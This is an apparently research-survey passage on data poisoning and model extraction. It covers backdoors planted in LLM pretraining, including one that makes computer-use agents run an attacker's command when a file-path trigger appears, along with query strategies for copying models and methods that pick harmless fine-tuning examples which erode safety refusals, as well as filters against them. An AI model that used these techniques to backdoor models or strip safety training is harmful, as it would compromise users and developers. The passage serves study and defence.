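An attacker who can't choose samples carefully may be able to add more poisoned ones instead. Researchers used to measure the amount needed as a share of the training data, which implied that poisoning a large model would take an impractical amount of text. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share.

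In Souly and colleagues' main experiments, the trigger made a model produce gibberish. They gave each model about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of training text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well at every size. They then resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on.

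The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. However, packing many poisoned samples into the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

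General damage to a model seems to depend on what share of its training data is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predict clean text after training on partly corrupted data, and found that the damage grows approximately as a power of the corrupted share. An attacker who wants to make a large model worse overall therefore has to corrupt more text as the dataset grows, while one who wants a simple backdoor may not.

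The near-constant number and the 3% to 80% range are compatible. Souly and colleagues used hundreds of gibberish documents, all made with the same recipe, so differences between individual documents probably averaged out. Such differences don't average out with only four or nine examples.

Souly and colleagues did not test more complicated behaviour, or whether backdoors from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined both in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same amount of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command when an ordinary-looking file path appeared in a request.

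The backdoor survived the clean training. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a prompt as a success if any attempt produced the command. The success rates were 13% for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. All three had seen the same amount of poison, so the larger models were more vulnerable. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, however, even the largest model reached only about 10%.

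These attacks used far more poison than those of Souly and colleagues. A share of 0.1% came to about 100 million tokens, while 250 gibberish documents contain about 420,000. Attacks on the largest model still had some success with about 500,000 poisoned tokens, but 250 documents may be too few for a reliable backdoor of this kind. The way the documents were written also mattered, which is a matter of construction rather than selection. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose did at least as well as sample conversations in every combination of model and trigger. Using SAILS at this stage would be infeasible because each run would require pretraining a language model from scratch.

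### Security tests with random poison

A developer who tests a fine-tuning pipeline with a few random poison sets could easily conclude that it is safe. In one experiment, Muhamed and colleagues poisoned a shopping agent to buy one expensive product whenever a user asked for a certain type of item. Two poisoned examples could be enough, depending on which two were used. Across 750 random pairs, the average success rate was 8.5% and the median was 0%, but one pair in twenty reached about 66% or more, and SAILS found a pair that reached 91%. A tester who tried ten random pairs would have a 60% chance of missing every pair in that top twentieth.

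Trying more random sets helps and requires no special method. The best of the 750 pairs reached 84%, close to SAILS's result. A tester could therefore report the average, the best result and the number of sets tried. But on the three main backdoors, the best of 1,500 random sets was still 21 points below SAILS on average, so a test against a well-informed attacker should also include a learned scorer.

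Muhamed and colleagues argue that claims about vulnerability mean little unless they specify how hard the attacker searches. Such claims should also specify what the attacker knows about the victim's model, because the chosen sets transferred poorly to other models. An attacker who has to guess the model may do little better than choosing samples at random, while one who can practise on the same model may do far better. Tests of defences should specify both too, since a filter that stops random poison hasn't necessarily been tested against a strong attack. Muhamed and colleagues did not test their strongest sets against filters or backdoor detectors.

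## How does an encoder help an attacker copy a model with few queries?

The customer's problem resembles that of a hospital that has a million unlabelled scans but can afford to have an expert label only a thousand. The hospital can use active learning to choose which scans the expert labels. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that model extraction is much the same process, with the victim model in place of the expert and its answers as the labels for training the copy.

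The simplest example from Chandrasekaran and colleagues shows how an attacker can save queries by choosing them carefully. Suppose a model gives one label to every number below some threshold between 0 and 1, and another to every number above it. An attacker who sends random numbers needs roughly 1,000 queries to locate the threshold to within 0.001, but one who always sends the midpoint of the remaining interval needs ten, because each answer halves the interval. For linear classifiers with two classes, the researchers found that about nine cents' worth of queries at Amazon's prices was usually enough to copy the model.

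Neural networks are much harder to copy than a single threshold. The attacker in that work could also create any input, while the attackers below choose from a pool of existing data.

### Selectors that rely on a half-trained copy

The attacker usually starts by sending a random batch of queries and training a copy on the answers. The attacker then uses the copy to score the remaining candidates, sends the highest-scoring ones, trains again, and repeats. *ActiveThief*, by Pal and colleagues (2020), applied active learning in this way to a pool of public data.

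A common score is *entropy*, H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the probabilities that the copy gives to each class. It is highest when these probabilities are equal. Another is the *margin*, the gap between the two highest probabilities, where a small gap means high uncertainty. The two scores can rank inputs differently. If the copy gives one input probabilities of 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.86 and the margin is 0.01. If it gives a second input 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.04 and the margin is 0.25. An attacker choosing the more uncertain input would pick the second by entropy but the first by margin.

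ActiveThief's entropy rule works poorly when the victim returns only labels. *Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 30,000 ImageNet queries against victims trained on four other image datasets. Random queries produced a more accurate copy than the entropy rule for all four datasets, including CIFAR-10 (75.6% versus 74.2%) and photographs of bird species (33.8% versus 29.4%).

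Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, combine uncertainty with two other criteria. In each round, their selector narrows the pool in three steps:

1. Keep the candidates with the highest entropy.
2. For each of these, compute how the entropy would change with small changes to the input (its gradient). Cluster the gradients into as many groups as there are classes, and keep the candidates nearest the centres.
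3. Find the earlier queries on which the copy still disagrees most with the victim's answers, and send the remaining candidates that lie closest to them.

The third step is indirect because the attacker can't know whether the copy and the victim disagree on an input until it sends that input to the victim. Karmakar and Basu used their method, Marich, to copy a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 1,863 pictures of handwritten letters. The copy reached 74% accuracy, compared with 53% for the best of five other selectors and 91% for the victim. When they copied a CIFAR-10 network with 8,429 ImageNet pictures, Marich's copy reached 56%, compared with about 41% for the best other selector.

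Jindal and colleagues try to get more reliable scores by training five different networks on the same answers. One version of their attack sends the inputs on which the five networks' labels disagree most. Another averages the networks' probabilities and chooses inputs by the entropy of the average. On CIFAR-10, the five networks' final majority vote was 82 to 83% accurate, compared with 75.6% for random queries.

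But most of that gain seems to come from adding stronger pretrained networks rather than from better queries. One of the five networks has the same architecture as the copy in the random-query comparison. By itself, it reached 74.2% on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than with random queries, and it was 0.4 to 2.5 points better on the other three datasets. The strongest of the five reached 87.6%, more than the whole ensemble.

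### Choosing every query before sending the first

An attacker with a separate encoder doesn't need to wait for the copy to improve. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) used such an encoder to copy models that classify the nodes of a graph, such as posts in a social network or products that people buy together. Earlier attacks on these models assumed the attacker could send unlimited queries, but a real service may limit them.

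Their attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture or weights and receives only a class label for each query. It does hold an unlabelled graph from the same source as the victim's training data. The attack works like this:

1. Obtain an encoder without contacting the victim.
2. Run every node in the attacker's graph through the encoder. The resulting features reflect both the node's own attributes and its connections.
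3. Use k-means to divide the features into as many clusters as there are queries in the budget.
4. Query the node nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Freeze the encoder and train a *head* on the returned labels. The head is a small network that turns features into a class.

Steps 3 and 4 follow the same rule that DFCS uses to choose images for poisoning. In this attack, the encoder also becomes part of the finished copy.

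How the attacker gets the encoder depends on the task. In the *inductive* setting, where the model has to classify nodes it didn't see during training, Podhajski and colleagues use an untrained encoder with random weights, which still mixes each node's attributes with those of its neighbours. In the *transductive* setting, where one fixed graph already includes the test nodes, the attacker trains the encoder on that graph without labels.

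### What the encoder adds and what the choice of queries adds

The table shows the copies' percent accuracy with 100 queries in the inductive setting. For the copy in the third column, the attacker trains the encoder and head together from the victim's answers.

| Graph | Victim | Whole network trained, random queries | Frozen encoder, random queries | Frozen encoder, chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
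| Reddit | 94.8 | 47.0 | 76.9 | 82.5 |
| CS | 93.9 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 78.4 |
| Physics | 96.0 | 89.9 | 86.0 | 91.2 |
| Photo | 93.0 | 81.2 | 85.0 | 86.8 |
| WikiCS | 72.5 | 61.6 | 63.0 | 65.5 |

The third and fourth columns show the effect of freezing the encoder. Freezing raises the score by 30 points on Reddit and by between 1 and 4 on CS, Photo and WikiCS, but lowers it by 4 on Physics. It leaves far fewer weights to fit from 100 labels, which helps if 100 labels are too few to train the whole network, though they were apparently enough on Physics.

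Comparing the last two columns shows that choosing the queries helps on all five graphs, by 2 to 6 points. On Reddit, the encoder accounts for about five sixths of the total gain, while on Physics the whole gain comes from selection, which more than makes up for the loss from freezing. These are averages of three runs, and on Photo and WikiCS the gain from selection is about the same size as the variation between runs. The improvement across all five graphs is more convincing than the gain on either of those two.

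Podhajski and colleagues did not report results for a copy trained end to end on the chosen queries. On Physics, such a copy might have done better than 91.2%, since training the whole network was the better option there with random queries.

In the transductive setting, the attacks used ten queries. For one choice of network, replacing end-to-end training with an encoder trained on the unlabelled graph raised accuracy by 14, 25 and 12 points on three citation graphs. Choosing the queries added another 5, 2 and 1 points. With other networks and victim models, selection sometimes added much more, up to about 16 points. Results from ten labels are bound to vary a lot.

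The chosen queries probably help by covering more classes. A copy can't learn to predict a class that never appears among the answers. If a class makes up 5% of the pool, ten random queries have a 60% chance of missing it, while 100 have less than a 1% chance. In 100 repetitions on CS, Podhajski and colleagues found that their selector covered more classes than random choice did when the query budget was small. The difference disappeared as the budget grew.

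The attack also takes little computation. On Physics it took about six seconds on an ordinary processor, while older attacks took 5 to 16 times as long and also needed the victim to return its internal features. Podhajski and colleagues say that the best previous method needed about 5,000 queries to reach similar accuracy. They also describe their method as consistently better than its rivals, but in their own results on WikiCS, an older attack reached 81% fidelity, compared with 74% for theirs.

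### Six other ways to choose

Podhajski and colleagues also compared k-means with other selection methods. The table gives the accuracy of the copies in percent. The random-query results come from the main experiment.

| Selector | Physics | CS |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 91.2 | 78.4 |
| Herding | 88.4 | 76.1 |
| Random | 86.0 | 74.2 |
| Margin | 82.7 | 75.4 |
| k-center | 77.3 | 54.5 |
| Farthest-first | 77.0 | 54.5 |
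| Entropy | 56.4 | 57.9 |

*Herding* picks nodes one at a time so that the average of the chosen features stays close to the average of the whole pool. Herding and k-means both choose a representative set, and they were the only methods that beat random choice on both graphs. Both k-center and farthest-first did much worse than random, probably because they tend to pick isolated candidates, as k-center did in the poisoning tests by Yang and colleagues.

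K-center can be useful when the attacker can make more queries. Jindal and colleagues added it to their consensus-entropy selector and raised accuracy from 39% to 46% on bird species and from 63% to 68% on a dataset of 256 object categories, though it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. An attacker with 30,000 queries has enough to use some on unusual samples, and when there are many classes, some of those samples may belong to classes the attacker would otherwise have missed.

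### Why an untrained copy is a bad guide

Entropy did 30 points worse than random choice on Physics. Podhajski and colleagues don't explain this, but a small example suggests why.

Suppose every input is a number from 0 to 10. The victim gives label A below 6 and label B above 6, except that inputs between 2.5 and 3.5 get label C. The attacker queries 1 and 9 and receives A and B. A copy trained on these two answers will put its boundary near 5, so it will be most uncertain about candidates around 5. If the attacker sends 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 as its next batch, the victim returns A each time, and the three queries give the attacker little more information than one would.

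It has also learned nothing about C. The copy labels 3 as A with high confidence, so the entropy rule does not select 3 as a query. If the attacker had instead spread its five queries evenly, at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the answers would have been A, C, A, B and B. These reveal the third class and place the boundary between A and B between 5 and 7.

Retraining after every answer would avoid the near-duplicates, as the midpoint strategy does for a single threshold. But it wouldn't solve the problem with C, because entropy measures the copy's uncertainty among the classes it has already seen. An encoder can separate unusual groups of inputs without labels.

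Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, found that uncertainty becomes more useful as the copy improves. They copied three CIFAR-10 classifiers using computer-generated pictures. With 1,000 or 5,000 queries, active learning lowered the copy's accuracy in three of six cases, with changes across all six ranging from −2 to +3 points. With 10,000 queries, it raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points for all three classifiers. They suggest that with small budgets the first batch is too small for the copy to learn which samples are valuable. Jindal and colleagues give the same explanation for poor choices in the first few rounds.

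Even with 30,000 queries, ActiveThief's entropy rule did worse than random choice, so more queries don't fully solve the problem. The queries came from a pool of 1.2 million general photographs, most of which had little to do with the victim's classes. A copy may be uncertain about a picture simply because it shows nothing the victim can recognise, and the victim's label for such a picture may be of little use in training the copy.

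### The pool and the starting point matter more

Oliynyk and colleagues made 180 copies of each of their three victims, varying the copy's architecture, the pool, the budget and the selector. The victims returned only labels. The choice of pool mattered much more than active learning. With 1,000 random queries against the most accurate victim, a copy reached 83% accuracy with CIFAR-10 itself as the pool, 73% with a similar but harder dataset, and 67% with generated pictures. With 45,000 queries, accuracy was 95%, 91% and 74%, respectively.

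This matters for the graph results, because the attacker's pool there comes from the same dataset as the victim's training data. Podhajski and colleagues tested how much the attack depends on this by distorting the Physics graph. Changing half of the node features lowered the copy's accuracy only from 90.0% to 88.5%, while removing all the connections lowered it to 77.3%. But a distorted version of the same graph is still easier to work with than a graph from a different dataset.

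The copy's initial weights also mattered, especially when queries were scarce. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images labelled by the least accurate victim, a network trained from scratch reached 50% accuracy, while one pretrained on ImageNet reached 82%. With 45,000 images, the gap shrank from 32 points to 5. The two networks also had different architectures, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. One pretrained copy reached 96% accuracy although its victim was 92% accurate, which the victim's outputs alone can hardly explain.

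A copy can be accurate without reproducing the victim's mistakes. In the experiments with the largest budget and matching architectures, the copies gave the same answer as the victim on 95 to 98% of the images that the victim classified correctly, but on only 21 to 51% of those it got wrong. An accurate victim is easier to copy with high fidelity because it makes fewer mistakes for the copy to miss. Oliynyk and colleagues advise attackers to choose an architecture for the copy that suits the amount and difficulty of their data, rather than one that matches the victim's. With 1,000 queries, a smaller pretrained network often did better than a larger one, even when the larger one had the victim's architecture.

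### Results that can't be ranked

These differences make it hard to say which published attack is best. Marich reached 56% on CIFAR-10 with 8,429 queries, Army of Thieves reached 83% with 30,000, and the pretrained copy just described reached 82% with 1,000 randomly chosen queries. But the attacker who reached 82% had images from the victim's own dataset, while the other two used ImageNet pictures. The copies also used different networks, so these results don't show that random choice is the best selector.

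Oliynyk and colleagues argue in their survey of copying attacks that a comparison is fair only if the attackers have the same knowledge. They sort the papers by the type of data in the pool, how much detail the victim's answers contain, and whether the copy has the victim's architecture. This gives 24 categories, of which a quarter are empty and the largest contains at most 11 papers. Only 7 of the 47 papers state whether the victim was pretrained, and only 18 state this for the copy.

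The survey recommends reporting both accuracy and fidelity, testing each part of an attack separately, and counting any queries the attacker uses to check its copy. Jindal and colleagues count these queries, setting aside a tenth of their 30,000 for checking. An attack limited to 100 queries would have few left for this. Podhajski and colleagues need no extra queries because they tune the head on the same answers they use to train it.

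## Which harmless-looking fine-tuning examples weaken a language model's safety training?

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that later fine-tuning can undo some of this safety training even when every new example is harmless. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) found that some ordinary examples do far more damage than others. Because these examples need no alteration or added trigger, a company that only wants to improve its model's arithmetic can cause this damage by accident, and an attacker could cause it deliberately by choosing which ordinary examples to supply.

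Researchers measure the damage by sending the fine-tuned model a list of harmful requests and having another model judge the replies. The *harmful-answer rate* is the share of requests that get a harmful reply. Papers use different requests and judges, so their rates are only roughly comparable.

### Comparing examples with harmful and safe references

Luxi He and colleagues started with Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of instructions and answers, and removed openly harmful entries. They then looked for the 100 remaining examples that would most weaken the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose harmful-answer rate was 0% before fine-tuning. As references, they used ten harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one.

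The first method uses the victim model as the encoder. It represents each example by the model's internal state at the end of the answer, then ranks examples by their cosine similarity to the harmful references.

The second method compares gradients and is a simple kind of influence score. It ranks each example z by

score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe,

where g(z) is the example's gradient scaled to length one, and g_harm and g_safe are the average gradients of the references with harmful and safe answers. A high score means that a training step on z should make harmful answers more likely, compared with safe ones.

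The subtraction removes whatever the harmful and safe references have in common. Suppose the harmful average, g_harm, is (0.8, 0.6) and the safe average, g_safe, is (0.6, 0.8). An example with gradient (0.71, 0.71) has a dot product of 0.99 with both, so it scores 0. An example with gradient (1, 0) scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When He and colleagues left out the safe references on Alpaca, the 100 lowest-ranked examples did slightly more damage than the 100 highest-ranked (53% against 47%). With the safe references, the rates were 4% for the lowest-ranked and 67% for the highest-ranked.

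The table gives harmful-answer rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 chosen by features | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| 100 chosen by gradients | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| Whole dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

For comparison, 100 openly harmful examples produced a rate of 65.8%. A hundred well-chosen harmless examples from Alpaca therefore did about as much damage.

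### Lists and maths

Every example the feature method chose from Alpaca was a list or a set of bullet points. The gradient method chose a more varied set, but 45 of its 100 examples asked for a list. When He and colleagues took their references from a different category of harm, 32 of the top 100 were maths or unit-conversion questions.

The researchers then fine-tuned on random list and maths examples separately. A hundred list examples from Alpaca gave a harmful-answer rate of 39%, and a hundred maths examples gave 56%, compared with 13% for random examples of all kinds. The researchers suggest that a model's refusals may depend mainly on the first few words of its reply. If so, training the model to start with the first item of a list could make it less likely to start with an apology.

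This early result holds only partly. The examples chosen with Llama-2-7B also weakened safety in newer models from other families, but by less. On Gemma-7B, examples chosen by features gave a rate of 49%, against 34% for random examples. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the feature method ranked examples in the wrong order, since its top hundred gave a rate of 18% and its bottom hundred gave 47%.

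Later tests were less favourable. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided each ranking into five bands and fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples from each band. The damage should fall steadily from the riskiest band to the safest, but He and colleagues' two methods produced this pattern in only one of 12 tests. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the original top hundred examples from Alpaca. Its replies to harmful requests averaged 1.59 on a harm scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca examples.

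Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* that outliers among benign examples can also weaken a model's safety training, so resemblance to harmful examples is not the only warning sign.

### Similarity to the safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that refusals are fragile if the model learned them from a narrow set of examples in its original safety training and the later fine-tuning task resembles those examples.

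Companies seldom publish their safety data, so Hsiung and colleagues trained their own models. They trained Llama-2 base models on general conversation data plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. They chose the safety examples either at random or by whether their features were most or least similar to those of the later task. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries.

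Models usually stayed safest when their safety data was least similar to the task data. With 5,000 safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 40% of the time after training on Alpaca if its safety data was least similar, and 45% if it was most similar. The largest gap without an extra defence was about 10 points, for the 13-billion-parameter model on SAMSum (70% against 80%). But the two versions of that model already differed by about 6 points on average before training on any task data, so fine-tuning may account for less than half of the gap.

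In one exception, when only 1,000 safety examples were used, the smaller model did worst on Alpaca if they were chosen at random. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the task. Using all 7,774 safety examples reduced the smaller model's rate on Alpaca to 32%, lower than any of the 5,000-example selections.

### Drift in the model's weights

Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead followed the model's weights during fine-tuning. They first trained one copy of each model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe answers. The change in the weights gave them a *danger direction* from the first copy and a *safety direction* from the second. They then fine-tuned the original model on harmless data and measured its movement along each direction V by

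p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖,

where θ₀ is the set of starting weights and θₜ the weights after t training steps.

In all three models tested, fine-tuning on either Alpaca or Dolly moved the weights steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. On Dolly, Qwen3-8B's weights covered much of the distance early, while its safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 even though the weights were moving more slowly. A model may therefore tolerate some drift before its refusals collapse.

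Artificially moving the weights along the danger direction also made the models less safe, so the link isn't a coincidence. But the danger direction comes from training a model to answer requests, so it may partly reflect ordinary instruction-following rather than harmfulness specifically.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues use the same directions to score single examples. They estimate how one training step on an example would change the weights. The score is how far that change moves the weights in the danger direction, minus how far it moves them in the safety direction. They also scale the change to a standard length in each part of the model, because short answers tend to produce large gradients. Without this scaling, the difference in harmful-answer rate between models trained on the riskiest and safest bands of the Dolly dataset fell from 69 points to 13.

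With the scaling, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the five bands of Dolly gave rates of 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%. The score ordered the bands correctly in 10 of 12 tests, a much better record than He and colleagues' methods had. Scores from the 8-billion-parameter model also ordered the bands correctly for a related 32-billion-parameter model. But the score depends on which intermediate version of the model is used to compute the gradients. Wang, Zhang and colleagues sometimes switched versions when their first choice didn't rank the bands consistently, so a developer who had to choose in advance might get worse results.

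### Learning not to refuse

*Safety Offset Learning* attributes the damage to harmless requests that a safety-trained model refuses because they sound dangerous. Fine-tuning on such a request with a helpful answer teaches the model to answer requests it would have refused, and this change can carry over to requests that really are harmful.

Wang, Hu and colleagues found that harmless-looking examples weaken safety training only if the model initially refuses many of the training prompts and cannot fit the new answers by learning a superficial cue. If all the prompts shared some odd feature, for example, the model could learn to answer prompts with that feature and keep refusing everything else. This would protect the model here, although a backdoor attacker wants the model to learn this kind of shortcut.

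One comparison used two training sets whose prompts the model initially refused at similar rates, 94% and 91%. After fine-tuning on the first set, which offered a superficial cue, the model failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests. It failed to refuse 69% after fine-tuning on the second, which offered no such cue. Each result comes from a single run, but the difference is very large.

Another comparison used four training sets with identical harmless answers. The model initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts in each set, and its harm scores after fine-tuning were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively.

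### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Drift and offset learning are fairly compatible, since drift describes the weights and offset learning describes behaviour. Wang, Hu and colleagues isolated the weight changes that set their examples apart from ordinary ones. These changes were slightly more similar to those from openly harmful training than a harmless control's were. The cosine similarity was 0.13 for one harmful dataset and 0.23 for another, against 0.04 and 0.20 for the control.

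Offset learning does not easily explain the lists and maths questions, though. Llama 3.1 refused only 2% of He and colleagues' top hundred to begin with, so it had almost no refusals to unlearn. Those examples might reduce a tendency to refuse that is too weak to affect the count, or they might work in another way, such as changing how replies begin.

The two findings about similarity also seem to conflict. He and colleagues' gradient score counts similarity to safe answers as a sign that an example is harmless, but Hsiung and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a task similar to the safety data tends to do more damage. Both may be right, because He and colleagues compare the effects of single training steps, while Hsiung and colleagues compare the features of whole datasets. Testing both measures on the same model and data would show whether they conflict.

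### Ranking examples by their shift towards compliance

Defenders can also use the scores that identify damaging examples to remove them. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) first compared Llama 3 before and after harmless fine-tuning. The model's features still clearly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but its features for harmful prompts had moved towards those associated with answering. The model apparently still recognised harmful requests but had become more likely to comply with them.

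DataShield therefore ranks examples by how far they push the model towards compliance:

1. Take 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and run both versions through the model.
2. In each layer, subtract the average features of the refusals from those of the harmful answers. The result is the *compliance direction*.
3. Use the layer where the two kinds of answer are furthest apart relative to the variation within each kind.
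4. Score every fine-tuning example by (h′ − h) · v, where v is the compliance direction scaled to length one, h′ is the features of the answer in the dataset, and h is the features of the answer the model would have given.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and the model's own answer has features (1, 1), which gives a projection of 1.4. A dataset answer with features (2, 2) has a projection of 2.8, so the example scores 2.8 − 1.4 = 1.4 and is a candidate for removal. An answer with features (1.5, 0.5) has a projection of 1.3, so the example scores 1.3 − 1.4 = −0.1 and can stay.

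DataShield uses the features at the end of each prompt instead of generating the model's own answer, which would be slow to do for every prompt. Scoring 10,000 Alpaca examples took half an hour on one GPU, compared with 3.5 hours for He and colleagues' gradient method.

### Safety after training on the top and bottom thousand

To test DataShield, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on only the 1,000 highest-ranked or only the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples. They also fine-tuned on 10,000 random examples, with and without the riskiest fifth. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on DirectHarm4, one of their three sets of harmful requests.

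| Model | Dataset | Before fine-tuning | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 | 10,000 unfiltered | Riskiest fifth removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 12.8 | 63.8 | 1.5 | 23.8 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 12.8 | 91.0 | 2.0 | 79.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 11.0 | 47.0 | 0.8 | 61.8 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 11.0 | 84.8 | 3.3 | 80.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca | 9.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 61.8 | 26.8 |
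| Qwen2.5 7B | Dolly | 9.5 | 83.5 | 10.2 | 78.5 | 51.3 |

The ranking separates the extremes very well. Fine-tuning on the top thousand examples raised the rate to between 46% and 91%. Fine-tuning on the bottom thousand left every model safer than before, except Qwen on Dolly, where the rate hardly changed.

Removing the riskiest fifth of examples helped in every case, but often not enough. On Alpaca, it brought Llama 3 almost back to its original safety. On Dolly, all three models still answered at least about half of the harmful requests, which means that much of the damage must come from examples outside the top fifth. A developer could remove more, but Zhang and colleagues tested only this fraction.

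They also report that DataShield beat the other filters in nearly all of these tests. The closest rival was usually LARF, which also compares features and took only ten minutes to rank the same 10,000 examples. Several figures look like copying errors, so these comparisons need some caution. For example, one rival filter's results on Dolly are identical for Llama 3 and Qwen on all three sets of requests. DataShield's own results don't show that pattern, but an independent replication would be useful, especially if it included the drift-based score.

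In Dolly, the risky examples were more often brainstorming and open-ended questions, while the low-risk ones were mostly classification, information extraction, and questions about a supplied passage. Brainstorming answers are often lists, which fits the earlier finding about formats. The risky examples also had longer answers, but when Wang, Zhang and colleagues sorted Dolly by answer length alone, they found no consistent relationship between length and damage. Length may therefore reflect the type of task.

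Some of the risky examples may not be entirely harmless. In one that Zhang and colleagues print, a user asks for help faking an illness to skip school, and the response provides it. Such examples could teach a model to comply with mildly bad requests, which would fit the offset explanation.

### The cost in usefulness

The main gap in the case for DataShield is that Zhang and colleagues report no measure of usefulness. The bottom thousand examples mostly teach short answers to narrow questions, so a model trained on them could be safer partly because it has learned to give shorter answers. An owner who wants a model for brainstorming would also lose many of the most relevant examples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to combine safety with usefulness on tasks that need long answers.

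The most direct evidence on whether safety filtering reduces the benefit of fine-tuning comes from He and colleagues' test on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Llama-2 solved 18.4% of the test problems before fine-tuning. After training on 100 random problems, it solved 21.0% and had a harmful-answer rate of 41%. After training on the 100 problems that the gradient method ranked safest, it solved 19.2% and had a harmful-answer rate of 19%. Filtering therefore more than halved the harmful-answer rate, but it may also have removed most of the accuracy gain. Accuracy varied by 1 to 2 points between runs, so the size of that loss is unclear.

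Developers can also keep the fine-tuning data and add safety examples to it. Hsiung and colleagues added enough to make up 3% of the data. In their smaller model, whose original training included 5,000 randomly chosen safety examples, this reduced the harmful-answer rate from 41% to 23% on Alpaca and from 37% to 3% on SAMSum. Usefulness scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. The rates fell further, to 17% and 2%, when the original safety examples were instead the ones least similar to the fine-tuning data. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a company offering fine-tuning could keep several safety-trained models and give each customer the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's task.

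All these tests used public datasets that nobody had assembled to evade a filter. An attacker who knew the compliance direction could look for damaging examples with low scores, and Zhang and colleagues did not test DataShield against this kind of attack.

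## Which properties of the encoder change what gets chosen?

Two attackers with the same pool, budget and selection rule can choose different samples if they use different encoders. Suppose a class of aeroplane photographs includes one plane seen from directly below and another parked in a museum hall. The plane seen from below will lie furthest from the rest of the class if the encoder responds mainly to shape, but the museum plane will if it responds mainly to surroundings. For a victim model that recognises aeroplanes by their shape, only the plane seen from below will be hard to classify, so only the shape-based encoder will help an attacker find hard samples.

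Nguyen and colleagues took the idea of using features to measure difficulty from Sorscher and colleagues (2022), who used self-supervised encoders to decide which pictures to keep when shrinking ImageNet. By keeping the hard ones, they could discard 20 to 30% of the dataset with almost no loss in performance. Poisoning is a more demanding task, because the encoder has to find the hardest few percent of a class, often in data unlike anything it was trained on.

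### Training with or without labels

In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues compare two ResNet-50 encoders, one trained on ImageNet with labels and the other, VICReg, self-supervised. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 victim, the supervised encoder gave the higher attack success rate in all nine combinations of trigger and budget, by 0.4 to 8 points. With a VGG-19 victim, it was ahead in only four of nine, and its average success rate was half a point lower than VICReg's. On traffic signs, VICReg was ahead in 13 of 18 combinations.

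Nguyen and colleagues conclude that supervised features help more when the victim's data resemble the encoder's training data, and that self-supervised features are better when the data differ more. The counts support this only weakly. The selection rule doesn't use the victim model, so on CIFAR-10 each encoder picks the same images whether the victim is ResNet-18 or VGG-19. Yet the supervised encoder had a clear advantage with one victim and none with the other, which similarity between the datasets can't explain.

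The traffic-sign results are also closer than the number of wins suggests. Four of VICReg's 13 wins were by 0.3 points or less, and its average lead across all 18 combinations was 0.7 points. The 18 results aren't independent either, since the larger budgets include all the pictures chosen with the smaller ones.

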